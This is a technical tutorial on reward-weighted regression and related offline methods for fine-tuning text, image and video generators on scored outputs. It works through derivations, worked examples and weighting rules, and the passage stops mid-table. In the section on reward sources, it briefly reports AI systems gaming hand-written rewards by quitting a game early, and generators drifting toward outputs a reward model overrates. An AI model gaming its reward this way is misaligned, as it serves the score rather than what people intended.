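# Reward-Weighted Sampling and Offline Reward-Weighted Regression for Aligning Generative Models with Preferences

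## Generators, rewards and what it means to weight training data

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is a method for fine-tuning a generative model on outputs that have already been scored. The generator can be any pretrained model that samples text, images or video in response to a prompt. Its developers collect a set of outputs and give each one a number, the reward, for how good it is. They then train the generator on that set with its ordinary loss, but multiply each output's loss by a weight that grows with its reward. This makes the generator more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well.

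Reward-weighted sampling does not change the loss but draws high-reward outputs more often. Filtered fine-tuning is the crudest version, giving outputs above a threshold a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The name RWR comes from a 2007 reinforcement-learning paper by Peters and Schaal. Papers from that field call the generator a policy. The reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the pretrained generator before reward-weighted training.

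### The losses that get a weight

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability it gives to a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable parameters:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise this probability for the responses in the dataset. In practice, programs minimise the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses this loss to teach a model expert solutions to physics problems. The loss gives every example the same weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the ordinary gradient with an explicit 1 in front of each example. RWR amounts to replacing that 1 with a number that depends on the reward.

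Image and video generators mostly learn by regression. To train a diffusion model, the training program adds a random amount of noise to a real image, and the network predicts the noise or something equivalent, such as a slightly cleaner version of the image. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that the squared-error loss comes from a bound on the log-likelihood, not the log-likelihood itself, so the match with the language-model case is only approximate.

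Flow matching is a close relative. In its simplest form, draw noise $\epsilon$, take a training image $y$, and pick a point on the straight line between them, $y_t = (1-t)\epsilon + t y$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network has to predict the velocity along that line:

$$\left\| v_\theta(y_t, t, x) - (y - \epsilon) \right\|^2$$

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* why the target refers to one image at a time. The velocity field that carries the whole noise distribution to the whole image distribution is intractable, but the velocity toward a single known image can be computed by subtraction.

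Each of these losses is an average of a per-example term, $\ell_\theta(x, y)$. Weighting the training data requires only that the generator's loss have this form.

Likelihood training also has a reading in terms of distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the order of its arguments matters. If $p$ splits evenly between two captions and $q$ splits 90 to 10, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is about 0.37. Maximising likelihood on data from $p$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi_\theta)$, which severely penalises a generator for giving almost no probability to something in the data. Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$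 instead, which is severe on outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

### Where the rewards come from

Sometimes a short program can compute the reward. Black and colleagues used the size of an image's compressed JPEG file in one task. But nobody can write a program that measures whether an answer is helpful or a picture fits its caption, and hand-written rewards can go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases, including systems that quit a game early to avoid losing points. So developers ask people to judge outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge them.

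The feedback can be very simple. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, showed raters three images for a prompt and asked whether each was good or bad. Their reward model learned to output 1 for good and 0 for bad by minimising squared error. With text it is more common to show two responses and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into rewards by assuming that

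$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the reward model trains to make the observed choices likely. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. That is harmless for ranking, but it matters once the number becomes a weight. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation before doing anything else.

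A reward model can score outputs that no person has looked at. Lee and colleagues had labels for about 27,000 images, added 16,000 unlabelled ones to the fine-tuning set, and used the reward model to score them. But a reward model can be wrong, and training will push the generator toward outputs that the reward model overrates as readily as toward outputs people like.

### Offline and online

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets two objectives side by side, and the difference sits under the expectation sign. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises an average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, while reinforcement learning maximises an average over the generator's own current outputs:

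$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The fine-tuning objective uses the same data as $\theta$ changes. In the reinforcement-learning objective, the data change with $\theta$, so the program has to keep generating and scoring new outputs. Training on a dataset fixed in advance is called offline, and training that repeatedly samples from the generator being trained is called online.

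RWR can be offline or online. Black and colleagues describe the method of Lee and colleagues as a single round of RWR, and get an online method by alternating sampling and training for several rounds. Fan and colleagues get one by replacing the fixed data distribution in the weighted loss with the generator's current distribution. The offline version is the main subject here.

Hu and colleagues compared offline training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard online algorithm for language models at the time. PPO needed four networks that communicated constantly: the generator, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a critic that estimates future reward. For models with 8 billion parameters, PPO used 12 eight-GPU machines, while the offline methods used 4. They estimated that the offline methods needed about 9% of PPO's total computing.

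### The procedure, step by step

Lee and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a public text-to-image model that usually got colours and backgrounds right but often drew the wrong number of objects. They wrote 2,700 prompts such as "two green dogs on the table", sampled up to 60 images for each, and collected the good-or-bad labels. They trained the reward model on those labels and used it to score the images. Then they trained the generator further on its own images, multiplying each image's loss by its score. They also added an unweighted loss on 625,000 images of the kind used in pretraining, because a model's own outputs are not very diverse and the generator can overfit to them.

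In general form, with $N$ scored examples, the fine-tuning step minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i), \qquad \text{commonly with } w_i = \exp(r_i/\beta)$$

Lee and colleagues used the reward itself as the weight, while Hu and colleagues used its exponential, $\exp(r/\beta)$. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharply the exponential weights favour high rewards. If four answers to one prompt have rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2, then at $\beta = 1$ the best answer carries 61% of the total weight and each of the worst two carries 8%. At $\beta = 5$ the shares are 32% and 21%, close to the equal weights of ordinary fine-tuning.

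These weights are never negative, so even an output with a very low reward pulls the generator slightly toward it, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes. In diffusion and flow models, as *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) observes, every noise level of an image shares one weight, so the weight doesn't indicate which stage of generation deserved the credit.

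The outputs needn't come from the reference model. Hu and colleagues took about 100,000 examples from existing instruction and preference datasets, many of them written by people, and scored them with the reward model. The procedure is the same, but the weights then reshape the dataset's distribution rather than the reference model's.

### Multiplying the loss or resampling the data

Instead of multiplying losses, one can build a new training set by drawing example $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$ and then fine-tune on it in the ordinary way. The expected loss of one draw is

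$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\, \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i) = \frac{1}{\bar w}\, L(\theta), \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_j$$

Multiplying the original data distribution by the weights and rescaling gives the tilted distribution. The expected loss under the tilted distribution is the weighted loss divided by a constant, the average weight. If the weights average 1, the two objectives and their expected gradients are identical. A generator trained on the weighted loss therefore learns to imitate the tilted distribution. This holds for any loss $\ell_\theta$, whether the model predicts tokens, noise or velocities.

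Training never sees the expected gradient, though. It sees estimates from a few examples at a time, and these are noisier under one scheme than the other. Scale the weights to average 1 and let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss. For a single random draw, the mean squared size of the update is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i^2 \|g_i\|^2 \ \text{ when weighting}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \|g_i\|^2 \ \text{ when resampling}$$

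If gradient sizes are unrelated to the weights, weighting is worse by a factor equal to the average squared weight. For the four answers at $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 1.75, and it grows quickly as the weights become more uneven.

*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives a toy example in which reweighting can move training from a better minimum to a worse one. The model has one parameter, with the better minimum at 1 and the worse one at −1. The examples that favour the better minimum should make up 60% of the data but make up only 10% of the sample, so each carries a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, when the parameter is near 1, an update on one of these examples overshoots and leaves it twice as far from 1 on the other side. A reweighted run that started at 1.1 ended at −1, while with resampling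 the parameter stayed close to 1.

The ordering was the same on real tabular data with small, three-layer networks. On a bank-marketing dataset, resampling scored 0.952 on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of classification, while weighting scored 0.931 and no correction 0.928. The weights in these experiments correct for lopsided sampling rather than express a reward. The results are a reason to try resampling on a large generator, where bigger batches and smaller learning rates lessen the problem, but they don't show that it will do better there.

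Resampling does not always have lower gradient variance than weighting. Schlegel, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction*, prove that its variance is no higher when weights and gradient sizes are independent, and lower when the heavily weighted examples have the large gradients. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) states as a corollary that resampling never has the higher variance, but this needs some such condition. If the lightly weighted outputs have the large gradients, weighting shrinks the updates that cause the variance. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) gives the general rule for an unweighted loss. Variance is lowest when examples are drawn in proportion to the size of their gradients and weights correct for the uneven sampling, which neither simple weighting nor simple resampling does.

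Resampling usually takes less compute than weighting. Weighting runs a full forward and backward pass on every example, however small its weight, so in the four-answer case half of the compute goes to two answers that together have 17% of the weight. Resampling mostly skips those answers, but it repeats high-weight examples, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that it may never draw some of the low-weight ones. Repetition is less of a problem for diffusion and flow models, which get fresh noise with each repeat, than for a language model, which sees the same tokens again. If one output has nearly all the weight, both methods learn almost entirely from it.

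### What makes it attractive

RWR uses only the reward's value, so the reward can be a black box with no usable derivative, such as a JPEG file size or a rater's click. Some competing methods send gradients back through the reward model, so they can't use such rewards. In the offline version, all sampling and scoring happens before training starts, and the scored set can be reused with a different temperature or threshold.

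Reward weighting requires little change to the code. Weighting adds one multiplication to the loss, and resampling changes only the data loader. This is probably why the method has spread so easily between fields. *TOPReward* (2026) multiplies a robot controller's flow-matching loss by a reward-derived weight and trains the controller offline on 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks. The weighted version completed more of the subtasks than plain imitation on all six tasks, though with only ten trials per task.

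The name "reward-weighted sampling" can mislead, because some papers use it for steering a model during generation rather than weighting its training data. In *Reward-Weighted Sampling*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2025) use a language model that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step, a reward model scores a provisional full answer, and that score rescales the language model's token scores (its logits), which changes which blanks it fills first. The language model's parameters never change. Other work pursues the same aim under the name "reward guidance", which *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines as drawing samples from a reward-shaped target distribution at generation time. This kind of steering adds computation every time the model produces an output. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal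 (2026) made a version that needs gradients from the reward model during decoding run up to 4.4 times faster. Weighting the training data requires all the extra computation before generation, so the generator then runs at its usual speed without a reward model.

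## What weighted training aims at

Two derivations justify training a generator to imitate the tilted distribution. One starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards good outputs and penalizes distance from the reference model, and leads to exponential weights. The other starts from expected reward alone and leads to weights equal to the reward. Both assume that the training outputs are samples from the reference model. Each derivation treats one prompt at a time, so the formulas can omit $x$ until weights are compared across prompts.

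### Exponential weights from a KL penalty

RLHF looks for the generator $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. If $\beta$ is very large, the best generator is almost the same as the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best generator produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

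A short calculation finds the best generator for any $\beta$ in between. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of $r$ in the objective, and the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

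$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every generator, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the only maximiser is $\pi^*$, the tilted distribution with weights $\exp(r/\beta)$.

Suppose a generator has four possible outputs for a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its weight and dividing by $Z$, which is about 3.43, gives new probabilities of about 0.15, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.29. The mean reward rises from 0.75 to about 1.76. The best output becomes about six times as likely, and the worst still appears about one time in seven.

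Knowing $\pi^*$ does not give a way to sample from it, because real generators have far too many possible outputs to list. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, turn the formula into a training loss. They pick the parameters $\theta$ that minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, which is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of samples from $\pi^*$. Nobody has such samples, but importance sampling replaces an average over one distribution with a weighted average over another:

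$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}\, \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The last expression is ordinary likelihood training on the reference model's outputs, with exponential reward weights. For a single prompt, the constant $Z$ does not affect which $\theta$ is best. With many prompts, each has its own $Z(x)$, which developers can only estimate, for instance from a batch.

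### When the generator cannot match the target

The rewritten objective shows that standard RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. Weighted likelihood instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. Du and colleagues call the first the inverse KL and the second the forward KL. If the generator can match $\pi^*$ exactly, the order makes no difference, because both divergences reach zero at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Otherwise, the two objectives lead to different approximations of $\pi^*$.

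In an extreme example of the difference, the outputs are points on a line. The target has two equal peaks, at −1 and 1, each a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The generator can only produce a single normal distribution.

Maximizing weighted likelihood gives the normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the target, which here means a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. This distribution covers both peaks, but about 70% of its outputs land more than 0.3 from both, where the target has almost no probability. Maximizing the RLHF objective gives a narrow normal distribution on top of one peak. Nearly all of its outputs are good, but it never produces anything from the other peak.

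Real generators are much more flexible than one bell curve, so their errors should be milder, but the same tendency remains. Where a generator doesn't match the target, weighted likelihood pushes it to keep some probability on everything the target contains, even if it then produces some poor outputs. RLHF penalizes poor outputs heavily and lets the generator drop good ones. This is some reason to expect more variety from weighted likelihood than from RLHF at the same $\beta$, though a generator that fits a narrow target well will also be narrow.

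### Linear weights from a lower bound

The second derivation needs no KL penalty, only the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$ and is an equality only at $u = 1$. Let $u = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the factor by which training has changed an output's probability. If no reward is negative, and the trained generator produces only outputs that the reference model could also produce, then

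$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\,r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[r \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Only the reward-weighted log-likelihood term on the right-hand side, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, changes during training. Maximizing it therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

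At the start of training $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $u = 1$ for every output and the floor equals the expected reward. Any generator with a higher weighted likelihood than the reference model therefore also has a higher expected reward. This holds even when the generator cannot match its target, because the inequality applies to every $\pi_\theta$. The floor and the expected reward also have the same gradient at the start, so the first small step of weighted training is the same as in direct gradient ascent on expected reward. Later steps differ because the weighted loss keeps using outputs from the reference model.

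The generator that maximises the weighted likelihood is again the tilted distribution, now with linear weights:

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, r(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}$$

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding formula for tasks with many steps, where the expected total of future rewards replaces $r$.

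The mean reward under $q$ is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$, with both averages over the reference model. The gain is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}[r]} - \mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

If every output has the same reward, the gain is zero. In the four-output example, the variance is 0.7875 and the mean is 0.75, so the gain is 1.05 and the mean reward rises to 1.80. The lower bound guarantees only 1.34, because it is loose when the probabilities are far from the reference model's.

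For other weights $w$, the gain in mean reward after an exact fit is $\mathrm{Cov}(w, r)/\mathbb{E}[w]$. This can't be negative if the weight increases with the reward, so exponential weights and thresholds also raise the mean reward. If the fit is inexact, only linear weights keep this guarantee. With exponential weights, the same inequality gives a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, and a few outputs with very high rewards can raise that average while the mean of $r$ falls.

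### How the choice of weight changes the target

The next table gives the target distribution for the four outputs under each kind of weight. The last two rows give the KL divergence from the reference model and the value of the RLHF objective at $\beta = 1$, which is the mean reward minus that divergence. In the column where 9 is added to the rewards, the mean reward is calculated from the original rewards.

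| | Reference model | Exponential, β = 1 | Linear | Linear, 9 added to rewards | Threshold at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Reward 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Reward 3 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Mean reward | 0.75 | 1.76 | 1.80 | 0.83 | 2.25 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.004 | 1.61 |
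| RLHF objective | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Linear weights depend on where the zero of the reward scale lies. On the original scale, the best output gets three times the weight of the output with reward 1. Adding 9 to every reward makes these weights 12 and 10, which are nearly equal. The variance stays the same but the mean rises from 0.75 to 9.75, so the gain falls from 1.05 to 0.08. With exponential weights, adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies both the weights and $Z$ by $\exp(c/\beta)$, so the target stays the same.

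Doubling every reward leaves the linear target unchanged, because the factor of 2 cancels, but with exponential weights it is equivalent to halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the spread of the rewards.

Exponential weights suit reward models trained on pairwise choices better than linear weights do, because the zero of these rewards is arbitrary and could even differ from prompt to prompt. With linear weights, the target would depend on where that zero is. Linear weights make more sense for a reward with a natural zero, such as the good-or-bad score of Lee and colleagues.

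Filtered fine-tuning gets the highest mean reward in the table, but it gives the first two outputs zero probability. Its target is the reference distribution restricted to outputs that pass the threshold, so the output with reward 2 stays three times as likely as the output with reward 3. The lower-bound derivation also covers filtering if passing the threshold counts as a reward of 1 and failing as 0. The expected reward is then the pass rate, which an exact fit raises from 20% to 100%.

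On the RLHF objective at $\beta = 1$, however, the threshold scores 0.64, lower than the untrained model's 0.75. Exponential weights with $\beta \approx 0.66$ give the same mean reward of 2.25 with a KL divergence of 1.14 instead of 1.61, and they keep all four outputs, with probabilities of about 0.05, 0.14, 0.32 and 0.49. No distribution with a mean reward of 2.25 has a smaller divergence from the reference model, because such a distribution would score higher than $\pi^*$ on the objective that $\pi^*$ maximises.

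This argument for exponential weights assumes that the rewards are accurate and that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the right measure of change. A threshold ignores reward differences among the outputs that pass, which loses useful information if those differences are real but keeps the model from fitting them if they are mostly noise.

### From relative payoffs to advantages

The lower-bound argument is older than the name RWR. In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton proposed the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that does not follow a gradient. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed under what conditions the rule is guaranteed to increase the mean reward, even though it can make large changes to the parameters. Gradient methods usually guarantee this only for small steps.

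Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization (EM), a method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977 for fitting statistical models with unobserved quantities. EM alternates between two steps. In reward-weighted training, the first step weights each output under the current generator, and the second fits a new generator to the weighted outputs. The lower bound equals the objective at the current generator, so raising the bound cannot lower the objective.

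Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the idea to robotics. They sought motor commands that make a robot's hand accelerate as required with as little effort as possible, without a prior physical model of the robot. The controller sampled each command from a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of the robot's state. For such a controller, the second step of EM is a weighted least-squares regression, which gives the method its name.

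The EM argument requires positive rewards, but effort is a cost with no upper limit, so adding a constant cannot make all the rewards positive. Peters and Schaal used the weight $\tau\exp(-\tau c)$ for a cost $c$, an exponential weight with $\tau$ in the role of $1/\beta$. After every round, they set $\tau$ to one over the weighted average cost, so the weights became sharper as the controller improved. In a one-dimensional example, updating $\tau$ this way made learning about four times as fast as keeping it fixed.

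On a simulated three-joint arm, two hours of training gave commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. After six hours of training, a simulated seven-joint arm followed its paths almost as accurately, though its commands were further from optimal.

Their version handled only tasks with an immediate reward for each action, which fits a generator that receives one score for a finished output. Other researchers later extended the method to tasks with many steps.

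In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derive exponential weights from a KL constraint instead of EM. They maximise the expected improvement over the policy $\mu$ that collected the data, subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) \le \epsilon$. The temperature $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. The optimum is $\mu \exp(A/\beta)/Z$, where the advantage $A$ is the reward minus the average reward in the same situation. As in the derivation by Du and colleagues, the last step fits a network by minimising the KL divergence from the optimum to the network.

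Because $\mu$ can be any policy or mixture of policies, this derivation also applies to datasets that the reference model did not produce. The KL limit is then measured from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the dataset, so the loss does not keep the generator near its starting point.

Subtracting each prompt's average reward matters because the training loss of Peng and colleagues leaves out $Z$, which would otherwise cancel any constant added to the rewards. Without $Z$ or this baseline, prompts with higher rewards get more weight in the loss and can take up more of the generator's limited capacity. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and two prompts have two answers each, with rewards 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 5 and 6 for the second. The second prompt then has 148 times as much total weight as the first, although the choice between its answers is equally important. After subtracting each prompt's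 average, the weights are 0.61 and 1.65 for both prompts. Dividing by $Z(x)$ would make the prompts' total weights exactly equal, and subtracting the average makes them nearly equal as long as their rewards have a similar spread.

The baseline was crucial in their experiments on simulated robots and animals. Linear weights have the same problem. Štrupl and colleagues note that when a network can't fit everything, training gives more weight to its errors in situations where the expected reward is high.

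### What the convergence proof assumes

These arguments show that one round of weighted training does not make the policy worse under certain conditions, but they do not establish what happens over many rounds. Štrupl and colleagues proved that RWR with linear weights converges to an optimal policy. Their algorithm draws new data from the current policy at every round, so the theorem applies to online training. A single offline pass gives the improvement of one round, which is $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\mathbb{E}[r]$ if the fit is exact, and is not guaranteed to reach an optimum.

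The proof assumes that the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, that rewards are positive and continuous, and that the starting policy gives every action some probability. Text of limited length satisfies the first condition. The proof also assumes no function approximation, meaning that the new policy fits its target exactly in every state, and this is the hard condition for a large generator to meet. Finally, it requires exact expected rewards, whereas a real system estimates them from samples. Štrupl and colleagues say that with function approximation, one can expect a local optimum at best.

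An experiment in a small four-room maze illustrated the theorem, with smooth convergence on average over 100 runs from random starting policies. With finitely many states and actions, the error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series, but convergence can be slower with continuous actions.

Adding a constant to the rewards slows this process too. In the four-output example, one round of linear weighting multiplies the odds of the best output over the second best by 3/2. With 9 added to the rewards, the factor is 12/11. In both cases, the generator converges to producing only the best output. That may be desirable in robot control, but people rarely want it from an image generator.

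The theorem excludes exponential weights for a reason that also applies to offline training. Peters and Schaal had assumed that a suitable increasing transformation of the reward would leave the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. With the exponential weight $3^r$, the first action has a weight of 3 and the second has an average weight of $(9 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 3.67$, so weighted training moves toward the worse action.

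This can happen only if the same output can receive different rewards. A fixed reward model gives each output one score, so exponential weights rank outputs in the same order as their scores. But if the reward is one person's rating on a five-point scale, an output that divides opinion can get more weight on average than one that everyone rates similarly and whose average rating is slightly higher. Averaging several ratings before taking the exponential reduces this bias. Single good-or-bad labels avoid it, because an output's average weight rises linearly with its share of good labels.

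### Flow and diffusion models

Language models can compute the log-likelihood that both derivations rely on. Flow and diffusion models train on a squared error instead, so they need their own argument. For flow matching on images $y$ from a distribution $q$, with $y_t$ again the point on the line from noise $\epsilon$ to image $y$, the weighted loss is

$$L_w(v) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, y\sim q,\, \epsilon}\Big[ w(y)\, \big\| v(y_t, t) - (y - \epsilon) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

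Fix a time $t$ and a location $z$. Many pairs of image and noise have lines that pass through $z$ at that time, each with its own velocity $y - \epsilon$. The network receives only $z$ and $t$, so it has to give one velocity for all of them. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the best choice:

$$v^*(z, t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(y - \epsilon) \mid y_t = z\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[w(y) \mid y_t = z\big]}$$

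This is the average velocity through $z$, with each pair counted according to its image's weight. As a simple example, suppose each image is a single number and the data contain two equally common images, −1 with weight 1 and 1 with weight 3. Halfway through generation, at $z = 0$, the line toward 1 has velocity 2 and the equally likely line toward −1 has velocity −2. An unweighted network learns their average, 0. The weighted network learns $(3 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 2)/4 = 1$, which moves the sample toward the better image.

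Ordinary, unweighted flow matching on images from the tilted distribution $w(y)\,q(y)/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_q[w]$, has the same solution $v^*$ as weighted training on images from $q$. Each pair of image and noise is $w(y)/Z$ times as common under the tilted distribution as under $q$, so the average velocity through $z$ counts each pair in proportion to $w(y)$, and $Z$ cancels. An exact solution of ordinary flow matching carries noise to the distribution of its training images, so $v^*$ carries noise to $w\,q/Z$. In the two-image case, it produces the better image 75% of the time.

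Fan and colleagues state this result as their first theorem for weights proportional to the reward, but the argument works for any non-negative weights with a positive, finite average. With $w = \exp(r/\beta)$ and images from the reference model, the learned distribution is the $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalised objective, even though training uses no likelihoods.

The same steps work for a diffusion model that predicts noise. Its best prediction is the reward-weighted average of the noise that could have led to the current noisy image, which equals the ordinary average under the tilted distribution. Multiplying this average by a known factor gives the gradient of the log-density of noisy images under that distribution. A sampler that follows the exact gradients in small enough steps of noise level reproduces the tilted distribution.

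Black and colleagues call RWR for diffusion models "not theoretically justified" because the weights in reinforcement-learning theory apply to an exact log-likelihood, whereas diffusion training applies them to a bound. They conclude that the procedure maximises expected reward "only very approximately".

The theorem describes the exact minimum of the expected loss. It assumes a network flexible enough to represent $v^*$, unlimited data and an accurate sampler, and under those conditions the gap between the bound and the likelihood does not matter. The objection applies when the network falls short of that minimum. The denoising loss then measures the shortfall as a sum of squared errors over noise levels, which differs from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, so a generator that is best by one measure may not be best by the other.

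Replacing the log-likelihood with a lower bound also weakens the guarantee from the lower-bound derivation. Weighting this bound by non-negative rewards still gives a lower bound on expected reward, but it is looser than the earlier one and generally no longer equals the expected reward at the reference model. A small improvement in the weighted denoising loss could therefore accompany a fall in mean reward. Practical denoising losses also often drop or change the bound's factors for each noise level, which further weakens the link between the loss and expected reward.

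Black and colleagues also judge the method by expected reward alone, which the tilted distribution does not maximise for any kind of generator. In the four-output example, an exact fit at $\beta = 1$ has a mean reward of 1.76, while always giving the best output would score 3. They are right that the guarantee is missing for imperfect diffusion models. But their remark goes too far if it means that weighted denoising has no well-defined target, because the target is the same tilted distribution as for a language model.

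## From reward scores to weights with a finite dataset

The tilted distribution covers every output the reference model could produce, but a dataset has only a handful for each prompt, sometimes only one. The developer has to turn those outputs' scores into weights.

### The weighting rules

Suppose the dataset has $k$ outputs for a prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. The table lists common rules for turning these rewards into weights, and shows how one extreme score or a change of reward scale affects each rule.

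| Rule | Weight of output $i$ | One reward far above the rest | Adding a constant to every reward | Doubling every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\exp(r_i/\beta)$ | Can take nearly all the weight | Same shares within the prompt | Same as halving β |
| Linear | $r_i$, if none is negative | Weight grows in proportion | Flatter shares | Same shares |
| Threshold | 1 if $r_i > t$, otherwise 0 | Same weight as any output that passes | More outputs pass | Same as halving $t$ |
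| Best of $k$ | 1 for the highest reward, otherwise 0 | Wins, with weight 1 | No change | No change |
| Exponential advantage | $\exp((r_i - \bar r)/\beta)$ | Can take nearly all the weight | No change | Same as halving β |
| Standardised reward | $(r_i - \bar r)/s$ | At most $(k-1)/\sqrt{k}$ | No change | No change |

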